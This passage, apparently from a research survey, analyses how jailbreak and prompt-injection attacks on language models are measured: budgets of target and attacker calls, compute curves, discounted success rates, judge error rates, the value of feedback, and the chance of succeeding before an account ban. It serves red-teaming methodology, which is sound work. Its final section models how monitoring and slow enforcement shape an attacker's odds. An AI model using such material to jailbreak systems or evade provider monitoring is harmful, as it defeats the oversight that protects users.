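An attack can save target calls by making more calls to its attacker model. To show this trade-off, He and colleagues choose a success rate *ρ* and find the smallest budget that reaches it:

*B*_ρ = the smallest *b* for which ASR@b ≥ *ρ*

They pair this target-call budget with the average number of attacker calls made within it. An attack is on the frontier if no other attack does at least as well on both numbers and better on one. The table gives both numbers for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 requests, with the target-call budget first. The Rainbow Teaming attack builds a grid of varied prompts and reuses what worked.

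| Attack | 30% success | 60% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 and 17.5 | 1 and 17.5 | 4 and 30.3 |
| TAP | 2 and 7.4 | 8 and 16.6 | 89 and 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 3 and 3.5 | 11 and 7.5 | 82 and 20.0 |
| PAIR | 3 and 2.3 | 13 and 7.1 | Not reached |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 3 and 6.5 | 14 and 17.2 | Not reached |
| GPTFuzzer | 5 and 5.5 | 53 and 29.6 | Not reached |

At 60%, the first four attacks are on the frontier. AutoDAN-Turbo is not, because PAIR needs fewer calls of both kinds. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain. An attacker worried about the provider noticing would choose ReNeLLM, and one with little computing power might prefer Rainbow Teaming.

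The first number in each pair is a limit and the second is an average, so they are not quite comparable. PAIR writes about one prompt per target call, so with an average of 7.1 attacker calls it makes roughly seven target calls, rather than the limit of 13. On average, at the 60% level, ReNeLLM makes about six fewer target calls than PAIR but about ten more attacker calls. ReNeLLM is therefore cheaper if a target call costs more than about 1.7 times as much as an attacker call.

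A frontier also doesn't reflect the size of a difference. In a second test, on Llama-3.1-70B, ReNeLLM and PAIR both reached 60% success. ReNeLLM used one target call and 3.83 attacker calls, while PAIR used seven target calls and 3.79 attacker calls. PAIR stays on the frontier only because it used 0.04 fewer attacker calls, a difference that could easily disappear if the test were repeated.

The tester's omissions matter more. The attacker-call count excludes the filter that ReNeLLM runs on each rewrite, which makes ReNeLLM look more efficient than it is. The frontier also covers only attacks that use an attacker model. On a different set of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, one fixed code-style template succeeded 62% of the time with a single target call and no attacker calls. If it did as well on these 100 requests, it would beat every attack in the table at the 60% success level.

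### Computation needed to reach 50%

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues put all the computation on one axis. Plotting the success rate against the average computation per request, counted as 2 × parameters × tokens for each pass through a model, gives a "risk-compute curve", which they summarise in two ways. The first is the computation needed to reach 50% success:

C@0.5 = the smallest average computation at which the success rate is at least 0.5

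If the attack never reaches the target, the value is infinite. The second measure, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total computation.

They tested ten open models with three attacks: GCG, PAIR, and a set of eight ready-made templates chosen at random. Each attack had up to ten steps per request, on 200 requests from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and they repeated everything with ten random seeds. Four of the models are versions of Tulu3, an 8-billion-parameter model, from successive stages of training. SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The table gives C@0.5 on HarmBench in TFLOPs (trillions of operations), with the success rate after ten steps in brackets:

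| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3, base model | 9.2 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 59.3 (100%) |
| Tulu3, after training on example answers | 52.4 (50%) | Never (42%) | Never (31%) |
| Tulu3, after training on preferences | 40.9 (67%) | 79.9 (75%) | 521 (52%) |
| Tulu3, after reinforcement learning | 25.7 (90%) | 72.4 (79%) | 504 (54%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.2 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 20.0 (99%) |
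| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 (94%) | 38.9 (97%) | 400 (73%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 21.2 (86%) | 31.3 (98%) | Never (36%) |
| Qwen3-4B SafeRL | 24.5 (83%) | 44.8 (75%) | 189 (67%) |

Tulu3 was hardest to attack after its first stage of safety training, and the later stages undid part of the gain. This pattern also appears in the ordinary success rates. Measuring computation adds more when comparing the two Qwen2.5 models, because the templates succeed almost equally often on both but need 2.8 times as much computation on the larger one. SafeRL's extra training made PAIR less successful but GCG more successful. Its protection also varied by category. The template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment, the hardest category, as on cybercrime, the easiest.

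Larger models look much more resistant to GCG when resistance is measured by the total compute an attack needs, which increases twentyfold from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But by the paper's formula, each GCG step takes about five times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B one. Only the remaining factor of about four comes from the attack needing more steps.

### Checking the judge's share

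The totals in this table don't agree with the formula used to calculate them. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and Ehghaghi and colleagues put its average input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. By the formula, one verdict on 2,000 tokens would take 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 operations, or 32 TFLOPs. The template attack needed at least one verdict per request, yet its totals for reaching 50% success on two models were 8.2 and 9.2 TFLOPs.

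The judge's input may have been shorter than that. According to the appendix, the experimenters cut each request to 1,000 characters and each response to 1,500 before judging. Including the judge's instructions, the input was probably under 1,000 tokens and would have taken at most 16 TFLOPs to process, which is still too much.

The GCG totals are too low by a similar factor. At the stated lengths, a single step against the Tulu3 base model should take about 36 TFLOPs for the template attack and 246 for GCG. The reported totals are 9.2 and 59.3, each about a quarter of the expected figure. The stated lengths may be in characters, at roughly four to a token, which would explain the gap, although the paper describes them as exact token counts.

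If every figure were off by the same factor, the rankings would not change, but comparisons with other studies and conversions into money would. Because the judge accounts for most of the computation in the template attack, C@0.5 for that attack is also close to a count of attempts, which a tester could report directly.

Average efficiency, as defined, does not reflect how much compute an attack uses. Suppose an attack's success rate rises in a straight line to 40% at 10 TFLOPs and then to 60% at 20. The area under the curve is 2 + 5 = 7, and dividing by 20 gives 0.35, an average success rate with no units. A second attack whose curve had the same shape but used a hundred times as much compute would also score 0.35.

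The published values, however, are in success per TFLOP and look more like the final success rate divided by the total computation. For example, GCG against the preference-trained Tulu3 crossed 50% success at 521 TFLOPs and finished at 52%. Dividing 0.52 by 521 gives 0.001, the published value.

C@0.5 is also unreliable when an attack's success rate is close to 50%. The template attack averaged 50% success on Tulu3 after the model's first stage of safety training, so some of the ten runs probably ended just below 50% and had an infinite C@0.5. The reported average C@0.5 is 52.4, so either every run reached 50% or the calculation left out the runs that did not.

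### Discounting late successes

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, build the cost into the success rate itself. Each request scores

max(0, *S* − *c*(*K*/*N*)²)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *K* is the number of calls after the first, and *N* is the largest value *K* can take. They set *c* to 0.2, so a success on the first call scores 1 and a success on the last call scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the step-discounted rate.

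The quick attack from the opening example still scores 50%, while the slow attack falls from 60% to 48%. With *c* = 0.1, the slow attack would score 54% and rank first again. The method doesn't determine the right value of *c*, so a close ranking may only reflect the choice of *c*.

The discount also depends on the limit. If the tester raises it from 20 calls to 100 and the slow attack still succeeds on call 20, its score rises from 48% to 59.6%. Failures score zero however many calls they use. By contrast, raising the limit worsens the average number of target calls, because every failure then uses more calls.

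Menon and Cheng tried GCG with 250 steps and PAIR with 20 on three small models from 2023 and 2024:

| Target model | GCG, plain | GCG, discounted | PAIR, plain | PAIR, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54.0% | 45.3% | 17.0% | 13.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0% | 39.0% | 31.0% | 24.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53.0% | 45.1% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

Every discounted PAIR score is exactly 80% of the plain one, so each success received the maximum discount, as if it had come on the last call. Menon and Cheng write that PAIR used all 20 iterations in their experiments, although under their definition an attack stops at its first success. The discounted scores therefore don't show when PAIR succeeded.

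For GCG, *K* is the step that produced the string with the best optimisation score. Menon and Cheng suggest that good strings often appear early, but their discounts correspond to a string found about 87% to 90% of the way through. The formula also divides each method's count by that method's limit, so step 250 of GCG and call 20 of PAIR receive the same discount, even though a GCG step differs from a PAIR call that returns a full answer.

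Menon and Cheng recommend reporting the plain rate beside the discounted one, which avoids some of these problems. But a reader who has the plain rate and the curve can apply whatever penalty suits the situation, and so doesn't need the discounted rate.

### Calls or FLOPs?

One reason He and colleagues give for counting calls to the target model is that providers limit calls and may suspend an account that sends suspicious ones. Menon and Cheng add that each call gives a monitoring system another chance to notice the attack, though they did not test one.

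Counting calls to the target model leaves out work done elsewhere, such as optimising a string on a substitute model. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their count also omits the number of tokens, the price of using the model and the work of writing templates by hand.

A FLOP count includes the optimisation that a count of calls misses, so it allows comparisons between gradient attacks and attacks that rewrite text. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* measures the attacker's computation and finds that prompt-based attacks use it more efficiently than optimisation-based ones.

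A FLOP count can leave out work done before the attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) counts the target and judge when they are part of the attack, and notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would register as zero FLOPs. The paper responds that developers will probably block ready-made texts, so the attack would soon stop being useful. That may be true, but it concerns how long the attack lasts rather than the resources it requires when used.

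Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOPs convert into energy, time or money by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so attacks ranked by FLOPs keep the same order when ranked by any of these. This holds only if the same factor applies to every part of an attack. Suppose computation costs an attacker $1 per unit on their own hardware and $5 per unit through a paid service. An attack that uses ten units on their own hardware and one through the service costs $15, and one that uses two on their own hardware and six through the service costs $32. The first uses more computation (11 units against 8) but costs less than half as much.

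The measure of effort should depend on who runs the target model. If a company hosts it, the number of calls is the main constraint. If the attacker has downloaded it, calls are not limited, so computation or GPU hours are a better measure.

### When two success rates can be compared

Two success rates that measure different things aren't comparable, even if the cost of each attack is stated. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the chance of survival for patients in general. They consider a comparison fair only if it makes sense to compare the two underlying probabilities and each success rate validly measures the probability it is meant to estimate.

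Two attacks' success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing, just as a trial can't fairly compare two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a study of Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. The study reported 89% success for an attack that varies the model's text-generation settings and 31% for GCG. But the first attack took the best of 392 responses to each request (eight from each of 49 settings), while GCG had only one. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produces along the way.

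They then tested whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses from each of the 49 settings. The chance of success on a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate rose with temperature because many requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. In another test, on Llama 2 7B, sending each of 160 plain requests 50 times at a high temperature succeeded on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same requests, but with a different judge. Anyone who reports the best of many responses should therefore also report what the plain request achieves with the same number of responses.

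Attacks run in the same software can still have different budgets. Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on the same requests with the same judge, but kept each attack's default settings. Some attacks send one prompt, while another may rewrite the request 20 times. Attacks that use the target's responses averaged 60% success, compared with 49% for those that adapt without them. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback helps on average, but the budgets differed too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of budget.

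The second condition, valid measurement, can fail when the test requests aren't clearly harmful. In one collection that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a request to explain how adult websites charge for subscriptions is labeled harmful. They judged that only one of the collection's ten requests about political activity clearly broke the policy it was meant to test. A model that answers such requests will have a high attack success rate without being unsafe.

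Measurement can also fail because of the judge. If a judge accepts a share TPR of real successes and a share FPR of failures, and the true success rate is *α*, the expected result with one response per request is

ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

A judge can be equally accurate on two target models and still make one appear much easier to attack. Suppose attacks on both models have a true success rate of 50%. On the first model's answers, the judge accepts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second model's answers, it accepts 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so one overall accuracy figure would hide the difference in its errors. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask for the judge's error rates on each target model and each attack.

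### Reporting across configurations

To show how far an attack's best configuration stands from its average, Maple and colleagues propose the Variant Sensitivity Measure:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

A VSM of zero means that every configuration does equally well, and a VSM near one means that the best does far better than the average. In a test of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the best of nine configurations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, so the VSM was 0.425.

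The nine configurations were three instruction templates, each with one, two or three rounds of refinement. Among the three configurations with three rounds, the mean was 59% and the VSM was only 0.14, so most of the apparent sensitivity came from giving some configurations fewer target calls. The VSM is easier to interpret when every configuration has the same budget. It also depends on which configurations the tester includes, since adding a few that almost always fail raises it.

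Maple and colleagues' data also let us compare the union of several configurations with a single one at equal budgets. Using up to three target calls per request, one round with each of the three templates succeeded on 48% of requests, while three rounds with the best template succeeded on 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 66% and 75%. With so few calls, refining the best template worked better than trying all three, although an attacker would first have to know which template was best.

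### What to state in a report

- **Success:** the definition, the judge, and the judge's error rates for each target model and attack.
- **Requests:** where they came from, why answering them would be harmful, and the results for each category.
- **Target:** the model version, its defences, and its temperature and other settings.
- **Curve:** ASR@b for every budget up to *B*, the stopping rule, and an uncertainty range that says whether it covers new requests, new runs or both.
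- **Target calls:** the average per request, with each failure charged at *B*, and the total.
- **Other costs:** calls and tokens for each attacker model, filter and judge, with any FLOPs estimate broken down in the same way.
- **One-off costs:** the total, and the number of requests that shared it.
- **Configurations:** every one tried, the success rate of each at the same budget, and the union with its total calls.
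- **Baseline:** the success rate of the plain request, sent as many times as the attack was allowed to call the target.

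## Do adaptive attacks still win when every method gets the same budget?

Attack papers usually give each method its own call limit, so a higher success rate may come from a better method or from more attempts. *Fair ASR* (He et al., August 2026) gave eleven attacks the same limit of 100 target calls per request and counted calls to attacker models separately. On average, best-of-N sampling and two fixed lists of templates beat TAP and PAIR, the standard attacks that revise their attempts based on the target's responses. The order changed in a second test with newer models, fewer calls and a different judge.

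### Eleven attacks with 100 calls each

The main experiment used 200 HarmBench requests and five target models from 2024 and 2025. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, judged the responses. The seven attacks that need an attacker model all used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Three others use fixed lists and stop when the list runs out, after five or eight calls. CodeAttack sets the request inside a programming exercise, CipherChat encodes it, and DeepInception wraps it in fiction.

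| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o | Average | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 97.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 95.5% | 96.0% | 89.5% | 83.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat (5 encodings) | 84.5% | 93.5% | 92.0% | 76.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 71.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
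| TAP | 91.5% | 94.5% | 58.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 98.0% | 72.5% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 89.5% | 38.5% | 16.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 74.5% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzzer | 78.5% | 82.5% | 27.0% | 15.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% | 11.0% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
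| DeepInception (8 templates) | 56.5% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 0.0% | 34.0% | 24.1% | – |

ReNeLLM's win is weak evidence that learning from responses helps, because the filter that steers its rewriting checks each prompt before the target sees it. Rainbow Teaming scored zero on gpt-oss-120B but reached 47% against the same model on another set of requests, so its average here is probably too low.

The winner can depend on the budget. On Llama-3.1-8B, TAP led best-of-N 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but best-of-N led 96.0% to 91.5% after 100 calls. TAP's early lead is about three and a half standard errors. Best-of-N's later lead is only nine requests out of 200, a little under two standard errors, though it also led 95% to 90% in a repeat on the 100 requests of JailbreakBench.

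Averaged over the five targets on JailbreakBench, the two attacks draw level at 30 calls:

| Target calls | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

Repetition alone can't explain PAIR's rise from 0.8% success with one attempt to 29.8% with five. Five independent repeats of an attempt that works 0.8% of the time would succeed on at most 4% of requests, so PAIR's later attempts must be much better than its first. PAIR may have improved them by using the earlier responses, or its first attempt may be unusually weak. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it didn't include a version of PAIR that made five attempts without using the responses.

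### Two models account for best-of-N's lead

In the HarmBench results, best-of-N's 11-point average lead over TAP comes entirely from the two gpt-oss models, where it led by 34 and 48.5 points. On the other three targets, TAP averaged 90% and best-of-N 81%, so TAP could have come first with a different choice of targets.

He et al. suggest that the gpt-oss models refuse in very uniform language, which would hamper AutoDAN-Turbo because it uses the target's response to look up a strategy. TAP and PAIR also did poorly on these models, perhaps for the same reason, but nobody tested this by varying the refusals.

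Two choices in the set-up may have skewed the comparison. The target models ran at temperature 0, so best-of-N could benefit only from changes to the prompt, and not from randomness in the responses, which Hughes and colleagues had found mattered too. The attacker model was small, and a stronger one might learn more from a refusal. When He and colleagues replaced it with Mistral-7B, PAIR's average on JailbreakBench rose from 54.4% to 62.6%, while Rainbow Teaming's fell from 77.2% to 66.4%.

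### What changed on GPT-5

The second test allowed 20 calls to the target model for each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests. GPT-4o replaced Llama Guard 4 as the judge and graded answers on a five-point scale, and only the top grade counted as a success. The test included ReCode, the researchers' own attack.

| Attack | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average attacker calls |
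|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack (8 templates) | 86% | 76% | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0 |
| Best-of-N | 33% | 36% | 7% | 2% | 12% | 0 |
| TAP | 60% | 31% | 50% | 12% | 43% | 49.6 |
| ReNeLLM | 96% | 83% | 31% | 54% | 21% | 18.7 |
| ReCode | 96% | 98% | 85% | 80% | 46% | 7.0 |

On GPT-5, TAP had a success rate of 50%, compared with 33% for the eight CodeAttack templates and 7% for best-of-N. Stronger targets, a smaller budget, and a different judge and different requests could each have contributed to the change in ranking.

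Most of the change for TAP and the templates comes from the targets. All five columns share the same judge, requests and budget, yet the templates easily beat TAP on both gpt-oss models and lost to it on GPT-5 and Claude. The budget can't explain the templates' decline either, because they never use more than eight calls.

TAP's lead over best-of-N depends partly on the budget. On the older targets, TAP was ahead at 10 calls and level at 30, so a narrow lead at 20 would be unsurprising. On GPT-5, however, TAP led by 43 points at 20 calls, far more than the budget alone would suggest. Best-of-N's random character changes may work poorly on these OpenAI models, since TAP also led by about 30 points on GPT-4o with the full 100 calls. Nobody continued the GPT-5 test to 100 calls, so it is unknown whether best-of-N would catch up.

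Results on the two gpt-oss models help separate the effect of the budget from that of the judge. With 100 calls and the old judge, Best-of-N succeeded on 79% and 74% of JailbreakBench requests. With 20 calls and the new judge, it succeeded on 33% and 36%. In the 100-call test it averaged 51.6 and 57.3 calls per request, which is possible only if it had succeeded on at most 60% and 53% of requests by call 20. The smaller budget therefore accounts for at least 19 of the 46 points lost on the first model and at least 21 of the 38 lost on the second.

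Other evidence suggests that fixed encodings now do badly against strong models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if four of five judges, each from a different company, agreed. Six static disguises produced 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5. They therefore worked on at most 1.0% and 0.2% of requests, while TAP succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0%. The budgets were unequal, since TAP could make a few dozen calls and each disguise had only one.

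ReCode ignores earlier responses and rewrites the original request for each call, which makes it a form of best-of-N sampling with a better source of candidates. It beat TAP, which reads earlier responses, by 35 points on GPT-5 and 68 on Gemini, with about a seventh of the attacker calls on average. On Claude, their scores were too close to separate. TAP's advantage over old templates therefore doesn't show that reading responses makes an attack strong.

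### Could the judge explain the difference?

A guard classifier may count too many attacks that use code-style templates as successful. It flags harmful content or intent, and a response to a coding exercise may repeat the harmful request without fulfilling it.

In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues scored the same 310,000 responses with WildGuard, a guard classifier, and with GPT-5-mini, which used a rubric asking whether the response carried out the harmful task. The judges agreed on 87.6% of the responses. But small disagreements add up when one accepted response out of 100 is enough for a success. Here are four examples for requests encoded as code, as the share with at least one success:

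| Target and defence | Guard classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B with SemanticSmooth | 94% | 54% |
| Gemma-2-9B with SAGE | 25% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE | 72% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with SAGE | 12% | 22% |

The problem also occurs outside code. For random character changes against Gemma with SemanticSmooth, the attack success rate was 99% according to the guard classifier and 41% according to the rubric judge. SemanticSmooth paraphrases requests, and the guard classifier flagged outputs for repeating the harmful intent.

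Without a defence, the two judges differed by no more than seven points on encoded requests after 100 calls, because nearly every request had succeeded by then under either judge. They differed much more on a single call, where the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B was 70% according to the guard and 50% according to the rubric judge. Results based on one or a few calls are therefore the most doubtful, including the 62% that He and colleagues report for a single CodeAttack template on the same model. Correcting for an error of the same proportion would reduce that figure to about 45%. But the single-call rate for random character changes was also twice as high under the guard, at 22% rather than 11%, so correcting only the template results would be unfair to the templates.

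The change of judge can explain only a small part of the change in ranking on GPT-5. When the eight templates were tested on the same JailbreakBench requests under both judges, their success rates fell only from 82% to 76% on gpt-oss-120B and from 89% to 86% on the other gpt-oss model. The much larger drop, from 76% on gpt-oss-120B to 33% on GPT-5, occurred with the same judge. TAP did at least as well on the gpt-oss models with 20 calls and the new judge as with 100 calls and the old one, so the new judge may have helped it slightly.

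GPT-4o's separate grades for success and harmfulness also did not match in this test. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, TAP and the templates had almost the same success rate (12% and 11%), but TAP's average harmfulness score was 0.184 out of 1, compared with 0.014 for the templates.

### What a more informative judge adds

An attack might benefit more from responses if its judge explained what was wrong with them. Tan and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with the attack that uses Jev's ratings to decide whether to refine an attempt or switch strategy. On Claude Haiku 5.5, its success rate rose from 14% within five calls to 31% within 40, compared with 25% for TAP at 40. With 100 requests, that six-point lead is less than one standard error. The evidence is stronger across five older open models, where the attack averaged 84.4% within ten calls and TAP averaged 72.6%.

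The attack differs from TAP in its judge, its list of strategies and its rule for restarting stuck threads, so any of these could be responsible. Jev's ratings guide the next attempt and also determine when the attack stops. If no answer passes the threshold, the program submits the prompt whose answer Jev rated highest. A better judge could therefore raise the success rate through better selection from the same ten answers, even if the attacker model never saw any feedback.

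The stopping rule alone affected both the success rate and the number of calls. Tan and colleagues took recorded searches on the five open models and calculated where each would have stopped under different thresholds. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the average success rate from 83.2% to 90.6%, and the average number of calls from 6.7 to 13.0. Raising it again to 0.9 increased the calls to 22.3 without any further successes. Because the attempts were identical, the extra successes came from continuing to search after answers that a lower threshold would have accepted.

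### Where extra attempts stop paying

The budget at which an attack stops improving depends on the target and on what counts as success. In their May 2026 study of simulated conversations, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues measured their evolutionary search at budgets from 10 to 100 attempts, using 50 requests. Their judge graded harm from 0 to 5:

| Target model | Grade 4 or 5, within 10 | Within 50 | Within 100 | Grade 5 only, within 10 | Within 50 | Within 100 |
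|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 76% | 96% | 100% | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 40% | 74% | 90% | 28% | 46% | 72% |

When grade 4 was enough to count as a success, attempts after the tenth added almost no new successes against Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. When grade 5 was required, new successes against the same models kept appearing well after the tenth attempt.

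In the grade 5 results on gpt-oss-120B, the search gained 18 points between 10 and 50 attempts and another 26 between 50 and 100, so it was still improving at least as fast when the budget ran out. These results don't fit Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues' conclusion that most gains come early and that attempts beyond 50 add little. The exact rates are uncertain with only 50 requests, but there is no sign of a plateau.

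The timing of a success doesn't establish whether an attacker learns from earlier responses. Best-of-N sampling also produces late successes, without using those responses, and easy requests tend to succeed early even when the attacker can learn. In *ADVERSA* (2026), three of the four jailbreaks in 15 conversations came in the first round, before the attacker had any response to learn from. The fourth came after GPT-5.2 had refused and the attacker changed its approach. We can't tell from one case whether a fresh attempt would have worked equally well.

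*IterInject* (2026) has a similar problem, because refinement also gives the attacker extra attempts. Against an agent running Qwen3.5-27B, this prompt injection attack succeeded in 24.2% of cases with a good starting template and no refinement, 18.3% with refinement of a plain injection, and 66.7% with both. The paper presents the combined effect as more than the sum of the parts, but no version of the attack made the same number of attempts from the good template without feedback. Giving the attacker the full history of its earlier attempts raised the rate only from 66.7% to 69.2%.

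### How to isolate the value of feedback

Measuring what feedback adds requires running the same attacker model with and without access to the earlier responses, while keeping its instructions, the requests, the target, the number of calls and the judge the same. Comparing TAP with best-of-N sampling doesn't meet this condition, because TAP uses an attacker model to write its candidates, while best-of-N produces them through random changes.

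An experiment can usefully withhold the model's replies from the attacker in two ways. Making the attacker start afresh on every attempt measures the value of the whole history, while letting it keep its own earlier attempts but not the replies measures the value of the replies alone. Bayoumi and colleagues used the second method in their hidden-reply experiment and found no statistically significant gain from seeing the replies.

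*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an experiment of the first kind, in which the attacker had to get past a monitor for cyber-misuse and obtain a harmful answer. After each attempt, the attacker learned whether it had passed the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The experimenters ran this 20 times for each of 100 requests, with up to ten attempts per run. If *M* of the *N* = 20 runs succeeded on the first attempt, they estimated the chance that *T* fresh first attempts would include a success as

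1 − (1 − *M*/*N*)^*T*

Fresh first attempts did better than the adaptive attack for every *T* above one. If anything, the estimate slightly understates their success rate, because when none of the 20 first attempts works, the formula gives a zero chance of success for every *T*, although the true chance may be a few percent.

The experimenters then used AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models improve programs and prompts by trial and error, to write better instructions for the attacker. The success rate of a single attempt rose from 20% to 26%, but fresh attempts still beat adaptive ones. Adaptive attempts did better only when the attacker could see three successful and three failed attacks from other runs, and then by a negligible margin. The experimenters dropped the later attempts for their main results. They also point out that Chao and colleagues never compared PAIR with fresh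 attempts.

Earlier outcomes can still contain useful information. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a new attack was about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack on the same request in the previous round had succeeded than if it had failed. An attack method that stops at its first success can't use this clue on the same request, because all its earlier attempts there failed. It may also keep returning to its early ideas, as PAIR did in long streams, while a fresh start gives it a chance to produce something different.

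More detailed feedback may help more than two yes-or-no results. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025) guides its attack with a loss, a number that is calculated from the target's output probabilities and falls as the wanted answer becomes more likely. This attack found 37% of its jailbreaks after the third round. PAIR, extended to 15 rounds, found only two more jailbreaks after the third round. The two attacks also write prompts differently. An attacker who sees only text can't calculate the loss.

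The clearest benefit from feedback so far comes from prompt injection. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that plants several injections during a single run of an agent, using the agent's visible actions to write each new one. When they removed all feedback from the same trained attacker, its success rate with up to three injections per run fell by 9.2 percentage points.

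The attacker had learned to rely on feedback during training, so some of this loss may come from facing unfamiliar inputs. An agent's actions may also be more informative than a chatbot's refusal, because they show which part of the task it has reached. In a separate test with feedback, the attacker succeeded against an undefended Qwen3.5-9B in 28.6% of 1,187 cases with one injection and 39.3% with up to three. Subtracting the 9.2-point loss leaves about 30%, so without feedback the second and third injections would have added only about 1.5 points.

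## What does a query budget mean for a deployed system?

Calls to a commercial model are cheap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out costs 2.8 cents, and 100 such calls cost $2.80. Rate limits and account suspensions, which He and colleagues cite as a reason to count calls, usually limit an attacker more than the price does.

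A rate limit determines how long it takes to use a query budget. If a service accepts 50 calls a day, 100 calls for one request take two days, and 100 calls for each of 200 requests take 400 days. A failed call in a laboratory only uses up one query, but on a live service it also risks getting the account suspended, which would end the attack even if some of the budget remained.

### The chance of success before a ban

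Suppose that each call succeeds with probability *s* and triggers a ban with probability *d*, and that the attacker continues until one or the other happens. Either the first call succeeds, or it brings neither success nor a ban and the attacker is back at the start. The chance *P* of succeeding before a ban is therefore

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*

which gives

*P* = *s* / (*s* + *d* − *sd*)

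A call that both succeeds and triggers a ban counts as a success, because the attacker already has the answer. If each call has a 2% chance of succeeding (*s* = 0.02), the attacker succeeds 67% of the time when each call has a 1% chance of triggering a ban (*d* = 0.01), and 17% of the time when that chance is 10% (*d* = 0.1).

For an attacker who stops after *B* calls, *P* has to be multiplied by 1 − [(1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)]^*B*. With *s* at 0.02, the results are:

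| Calls allowed | No bans | *d* = 0.01 | *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 64% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 67% | 17% |

If every call carries a 10% risk of a ban, the attack lasts 8.5 calls on average, and the attacker rarely gets to use a budget of 100 calls. The operator of such a service therefore learns more from ASR@10 than from ASR@100.

The model assumes that calls are independent, that *s* and *d* stay constant, that the attacker has one account, and that a ban takes effect immediately. Real services will violate these assumptions, which can make the model's estimates too high or too low. Suppose half of the requests have a success rate of 0.04 and the other half can never succeed. The average is still 0.02, but with *d* at 0.01 the overall chance of success falls from 67% to 40%.

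Slow enforcement helps the attacker. If the provider detects the abuse with probability 0.1 on each call, but the attacker can make another 20 calls before the provider closes the account, the attacker's chance of success rises from 17% to 45%. Some of the detection that OpenAI describes for GPT-6 Astra happens offline, after the model has replied.

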